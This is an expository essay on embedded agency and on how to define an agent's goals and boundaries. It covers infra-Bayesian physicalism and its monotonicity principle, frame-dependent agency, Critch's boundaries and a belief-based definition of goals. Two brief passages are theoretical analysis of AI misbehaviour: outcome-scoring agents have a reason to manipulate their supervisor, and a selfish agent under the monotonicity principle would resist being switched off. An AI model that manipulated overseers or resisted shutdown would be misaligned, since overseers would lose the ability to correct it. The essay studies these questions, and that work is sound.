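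This matters most for a further kind of goal, which scores how the agent decides instead of what results. Suppose an agent wants a supervisor's approval. If it scores results, it has a reason to manipulate the supervisor. If it tries to *be* the decision procedure that the supervisor would approve of most, it has no direct reason to do so, though it may still settle on a procedure that only looks safe. But *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* treats the boundary as part of how the world is modeled, not part of the world itself, and an agent may discover this. If it came to think of itself as the entire universe, it would no longer have a separate way of deciding to score. Its goal would become an ordinary goal about states of the world, without whatever safety the original goal offered.

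### Beliefs about physics and programs

In late 2021, Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* proposed a theory whose hypotheses contain no boundary between agent and world. One of their objections to agents like AIXI is that AIXI describes the world through its inputs, so it can easily describe a world in which the laws of physics change as soon as every pixel of its camera goes black. If the extra clause takes 15 bits, this hypothesis has 1/32,768 of the weight of the one without it, and no observation counts against it until the camera goes dark. AIXI therefore gives some weight to the possibility that putting a towel over the lens will change the laws of physics. In a description that starts from particles, the camera is a complicated object with no special importance, and a law that mentioned it would take far more bits.

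The theory builds on *infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Appel developed for agents too small to have a true hypothesis about the world. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions, rather than the single one a Bayesian agent has, and assigns no probabilities to which of them is right. It chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

The agent has beliefs about mathematics as well as physics. For a finite collection of programs, there are different possible lists of what each program returns. In one list the program for 7 × 9 returns 63, and in another it returns 64. A hypothesis is a joint belief about which list is correct and what the physical world is like. It might include the claim that a certain calculator displays 63 if the program returns 63, and 64 if it returns 64. Different hypotheses can describe the physical world in different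 terms, such as tables, atoms or quantum fields.

The *bridge transform* then uses such a belief to determine which programs the physical world is running. Roughly, a program is running if the physical world would have been different had the program's answer been different. The calculator's display shows the answer to 7 × 9, so the world is running the program that computes it. If nobody and nothing computed 7 × 9, the physical facts would be consistent with more than one answer, and the program wouldn't be running. The agent therefore has to be uncertain even about arithmetic. If it were certain that the answer was 63, every physical state would be consistent with only that answer, and every program would count as running everywhere.

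The transform attaches to each physical state the set of answer lists that the state leaves open. With one program that returns 0 or 1, the set {0, 1} means that the program isn't running, and {1} means that it is running and returns 1. With two programs, the set might contain only the lists on which they agree. One could then learn from the physical state that their answers match, but not what either answer is. The main condition is that if the true list is swapped for any other in the set, the original belief must still allow the result.

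A program can also be running with some probability. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.2 if the program returns 0, and with probability 0.7 if it returns 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.3 for "off", a total of 0.5. This overlap is the part of the lamp's behavior that doesn't depend on what the program returns, so the probability that the program isn't running is at most 0.5.

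### Goals about what is running

Kosoy and Appel then define the agent's utility over the list of answers and the set that physics leaves open. (They use a loss, where lower is better, but the idea is the same.) Every hypothesis includes both, whatever vocabulary it uses for physics, so the utility function never needs translating when the agent's theory of physics changes.

To want diamonds, an agent needs a program that simulates some theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition. A history with diamonds in it is real if the world is running the simulation of that history. The atoms in an actual diamond go through the states that the program would calculate, so one could in principle read the program's answers from them. If the agent later adopts quantum field theory, it applies the bridge transform to its new hypothesis and checks whether the same program is running. Kosoy and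 Appel also considered giving each hypothesis its own map from physical states to the things the agent values, as Kosoy suggests in her review of *The Pointers Problem*. They rejected this option here because it would bring back the towel problem. A hypothesis could add, with little extra complexity, that the strength of electromagnetism doubles if all the paperclips are red.

An agent that cares only about its own experiences can also be described this way, because its source code is one of the programs. The agent has had an experience if the world has run its code on the corresponding input and on every earlier stage of the same history. The hypothesis doesn't have to identify a camera as "mine", and it may contain no copies of the agent, one, or several.

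The agent makes choices in a similar way. To evaluate a plan, it keeps only the possibilities in which its code, when the world really runs it, returns what the plan says. This requires the agent's beliefs to leave its own future answers open, without assigning them probabilities. Emmy could then compare the two bills without dividing by zero. But she would have to treat her choice as unsettled, and the theory doesn't explain how she should do so if she has already proved which bill she will take. Kosoy and Appel call this part of the definition tentative.

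The result is an unusually complete answer to the designer's problem, since it covers changes of vocabulary, unobserved things and the agent's own place in the world. Some people will reject it, however, because it assigns value to computations regardless of what runs them. Kosoy and Appel score a diamond maximizer by the best history that the world is running, so a computer that simulated a universe full of diamonds would apparently satisfy it. Similarly, a friend whom Nozick's machine simulated in enough detail would count as a friend, much as Chalmers thinks. But a designer who wants *this* floor clean does not want a clean floor in a simulation.

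Someone also has to write the program that defines what the agent wants. Classical and quantum definitions of diamond might agree in our universe and disagree in others, and Kosoy and Appel say there is no right choice between them. They suppose that human preferences involve some "theory of people" implicit in our brains. Finding that theory and writing it down would be the pointers problem again.

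Which programs are running may also not be an objective fact. If a hypothesis simply specifies the answer to a sum, the bridge transform counts that sum as running, so whether it is running seems to depend on the agent's beliefs. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent that has learned the answer is part of the physical world, so the answer is present there. This is a good reply for answers the agent has learned, but it doesn't help with an answer that the designer put into the agent's hypotheses and nobody ever worked out.

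### More is never worse

Under the theory, the agent can be sure that a program is running but never that one isn't, because a closer look at the world might reveal small details that depend on the program. Since the agent prepares for the worst, it acts as if any program that could make things worse might be running.

Suppose one program is a person in misery, worth −10 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. If the world is running the program, the agent's score is −10. If the program seems not to be running, the worst case is that it is running unnoticed, so the score is still −10, and the agent has no reason to prevent the misery. Now suppose a second program is a happy person, worth 10 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. The agent scores 10 if this program is definitely running and 0 otherwise, so it has a reason to run it. An agent of this kind can therefore act only on goals for which running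 more programs never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the *monotonicity principle*.

For a selfish agent, the principle means that death is always the worst outcome and that an extra copy never does harm, because the definition scores the agent by its best-off copy. Such an agent would have a strong reason to resist being switched off. For an agent that cares about others, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters, and no amount of suffering is worse than an empty world. Most people think some lives and some worlds are worse than nothing, so the principle excludes a large part of ordinary morality.

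Kosoy and Appel offer four responses, which they list roughly in order of plausibility.

| Response | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Perfect physicalists obey the principle, but people aren't perfect physicalists. | People would then need a separate theory, for agents who see themselves as special in a world that has no special place for them. |
| Something is wrong with the formalism, for example because it should assume that as few programs as possible are running. | Describing the world in more detail would no longer only narrow the agent's beliefs, which might interfere with learning. |
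| Nobody can be certain that death is the end, so an agent that seems to prefer death may be hoping for something after it. | This reinterprets the preference and doesn't allow it as it stands. |
| Accept the principle. | It conflicts with what people seem to want. |

They also ask how bad it would be if an AI followed the principle on someone's behalf. The AI would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and a future even worse than that, but they think something must already have gone badly wrong for those to be the only options. It could also go wrong by creating several separate worlds, one good and the others terrible, though it would usually have no incentive to. They admit they may have overlooked other cases. This seems too relaxed, because misery can arise as a by-product even when the AI has no incentive to create it, and the AI would have no reason of its own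 to avoid it.

A year later, Kosoy still considered the principle the strongest objection to the theory, and every answer she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. A later version of the theory uses the second response. It starts from the beliefs on which as few programs as possible are running, then adds only what the definition of a legitimate belief requires. In the example, the world without the miserable person now scores 0, so the agent has a reason to prefer it. Applying the new transform twice gives the same result as applying it once, which is a sign that it is well behaved. But if an agent assumes a program isn't running because nothing at its present level of detail depends on it, the agent can be surprised to find, at a finer level of detail, that the program is running. The original agent could not be surprised in this way, because it had always allowed for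 that possibility.

In 2021 the theory consisted mostly of definitions and their basic properties. Kosoy and Appel had not proved that an agent of this kind would learn well, and they listed such proofs among their next steps.

### Whether there is a line to find

If agents are made of the same stuff as everything else, any line around them may seem arbitrary. A person constantly exchanges atoms with air and food, and physics has no special law for the atoms inside. On this view, "agent" and "environment" are terms in somebody's model. People who accept this often add that the line is still useful, because you can't ask what something is trying to do without saying which thing you mean.

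In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general claim about agency. They start from a common definition of an agent as a distinct individual that is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

The physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick illustrates the first condition, since the stick is part of the person for some purposes and not for others. In a learning program, drawing the boundary around all the layers of a neural network or only the last few can change which behaviour counts as best. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables a causal model includes. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal.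 A rule that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself must change.

Someone could object that the first condition doesn't make agency relative, because a person and a person with a stick are different things and would naturally have different properties. Abel and colleagues anticipate this and rest their case on all four conditions together. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a proof and a mathematical definition of a frame to later work.

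The case about goals has some mathematical support. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any inputs and wants to describe it in terms of goals and beliefs. A description is acceptable if the system's behaviour is the best way to reach the goal in the environment the system supposedly believes in. They show that every system has at least one acceptable description, though it may be trivial. Most have many, and the theorist can vary the goal and the supposed environment together.

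Agency can depend on the frame without every choice of frame being equally good. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but a physicist who knows two trains' velocities relative to the ground can work out the speed of one relative to the other. Cartesian frames offer a similar way to relate choices, because different frames can share the same set of possible worlds. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* mentions usefulness as a possible test for choosing a frame but doesn't settle the question.

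In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed a definition of a boundary by which some boundaries are measurably better than others. He divides the world at each moment into an inside, an outside, and a boundary between them. The boundary has a passive part, such as a sensor, through which the outside affects the inside, and an active part, such as a wheel, through which the inside affects the outside. This is a version of a Markov blanket that accounts for the direction of influence over time. The boundary is good if little information crosses it by any other route. The inward leak is the amount of information, in bits, that the present state of the outside gives about the next state of the inside and the active part, given the present state of the inside and the boundary. The outward leak is measured the same way in the opposite direction.

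Suppose one bit of the cleaning robot's memory copies the camera's reading at every step, and the reading is as unpredictable as a coin toss. If the camera is the passive part of the boundary, the outside provides no further information about the bit, and the leak is 0. If the camera is left outside the boundary and nothing takes its place, the leak is 1 bit per step. If a magnet passes unpredictably on 1% of steps and flips the bit, the first boundary leaks about 0.08 bits per step, still much less than the second.

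So a boundary at the camera is better than an arbitrary one, whether or not anyone finds it convenient. But there may be many good boundaries. A cell, a person and a household could each have one, and a sealed box containing a stone has a perfect one, so a good boundary isn't enough to make something an agent. Somebody also has to choose the variables and their probabilities before a boundary can be measured. Abel and colleagues count Markov blankets as one way to specify the boundary in a frame, so Critch's definition is compatible with theirs. It shows that one of the four choices, the boundary, has better and worse answers once the variables are given.

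Drawing a boundary around an agent at one moment doesn't settle which thing is the same agent a minute later. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, therefore looks for patterns that extend through time as well as space. A pattern counts as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable, as half a living organism makes the other half more likely. Suppose two halves of a pattern each have probability 0.01 and occur together with probability 0.005. If they were independent, they would occur together with probability 0.0001, so the whole is 50 times more probable than it would be if the halves were unrelated. Larger patterns can be divided in many ways, and the test uses the division that gives the lowest ratio. Soap bubbles also pass the test, and the thesis doesn't attempt to define goals. For large systems, the calculation is infeasible without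 rough approximations.

Engineers sometimes build a boundary into an agent deliberately. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) places this boundary, in AI agents based on language models, between the learned model and the software that runs its tools. This is a description of the agents' design, not a claim about minds.

Moving the boundary between agent and environment changes the meaning only of goals that mention the agent, so the dispute has limited importance for goals. Whether a robot's counter is considered part of the robot could affect what "my reward" refers to, but not what "a clean floor" means.

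### Likely only if she acts

A proposal from 2026 defines an agent's goals in terms of her own beliefs. On this account, an embedded agent divides the world into herself, the external world and whatever connects them. Her model of the world includes a model of herself. Her goals are the events that are probable in her world model only because she will act to bring them about.

The definition is attractive because it needs no scores for complete worlds and the goals are in the agent's own vocabulary from the start. Suppose Emmy thinks her kitchen floor will be clean tonight with probability 0.9, and that the probability would be 0.05 if she did nothing. The clean floor is then one of her goals. She also thinks the sun will rise tomorrow, but that isn't one of her goals because it doesn't depend on her.

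The definition as stated doesn't separate what a person intends from what she merely foresees, a distinction philosophers have long made. Emmy expects to wear down the broom's bristles tonight with probability 0.9, and if she did nothing the probability would be close to 0. Worn bristles therefore fit the definition as well as the clean floor does, although she would much rather keep the broom as it is. The same problem arises with a smoker who expects to give in and light a cigarette this evening but wishes she wouldn't.

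One could repair the definition by asking what Emmy expects if something gets in her way. A goal would then be an event that stays likely when the usual route to it is blocked. If the broom breaks, she will use the vacuum cleaner, so the floor will probably still be clean. The bristles will not get any more worn, because she won't rub them against a wall instead. The test therefore rules out wearing down the bristles as a goal. But if every way of cleaning wakes the baby, waking the baby passes too. Smoking may also pass, since the smoker may walk to another shop if the first one is closed.

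The definition used by McGregor and colleagues gives a different result for the broom. They say a system has a goal if its behaviour makes some event as probable as possible. Emmy could have swept all night but stops when the floor is clean, so her behaviour doesn't make worn bristles as probable as possible. But this holds only if we assume she believes she could go on. If the theorist may attribute any beliefs to her, worn bristles become a possible goal again.

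The definition also leaves out things that people want but don't expect to happen. A woman who writes weekly letters for a prisoner's release, and thinks they have a 5% chance of working, is surely pursuing a goal, but the release isn't a probable event in her model.

Jeffrey's theory handles these cases because it gives every proposition a desirability as well as a probability. Worn bristles are probable and undesirable, and the prisoner's release is improbable and very desirable. The 2026 proposal uses only probabilities, and both kinds of counterexample arise because it has no separate measure of desirability.
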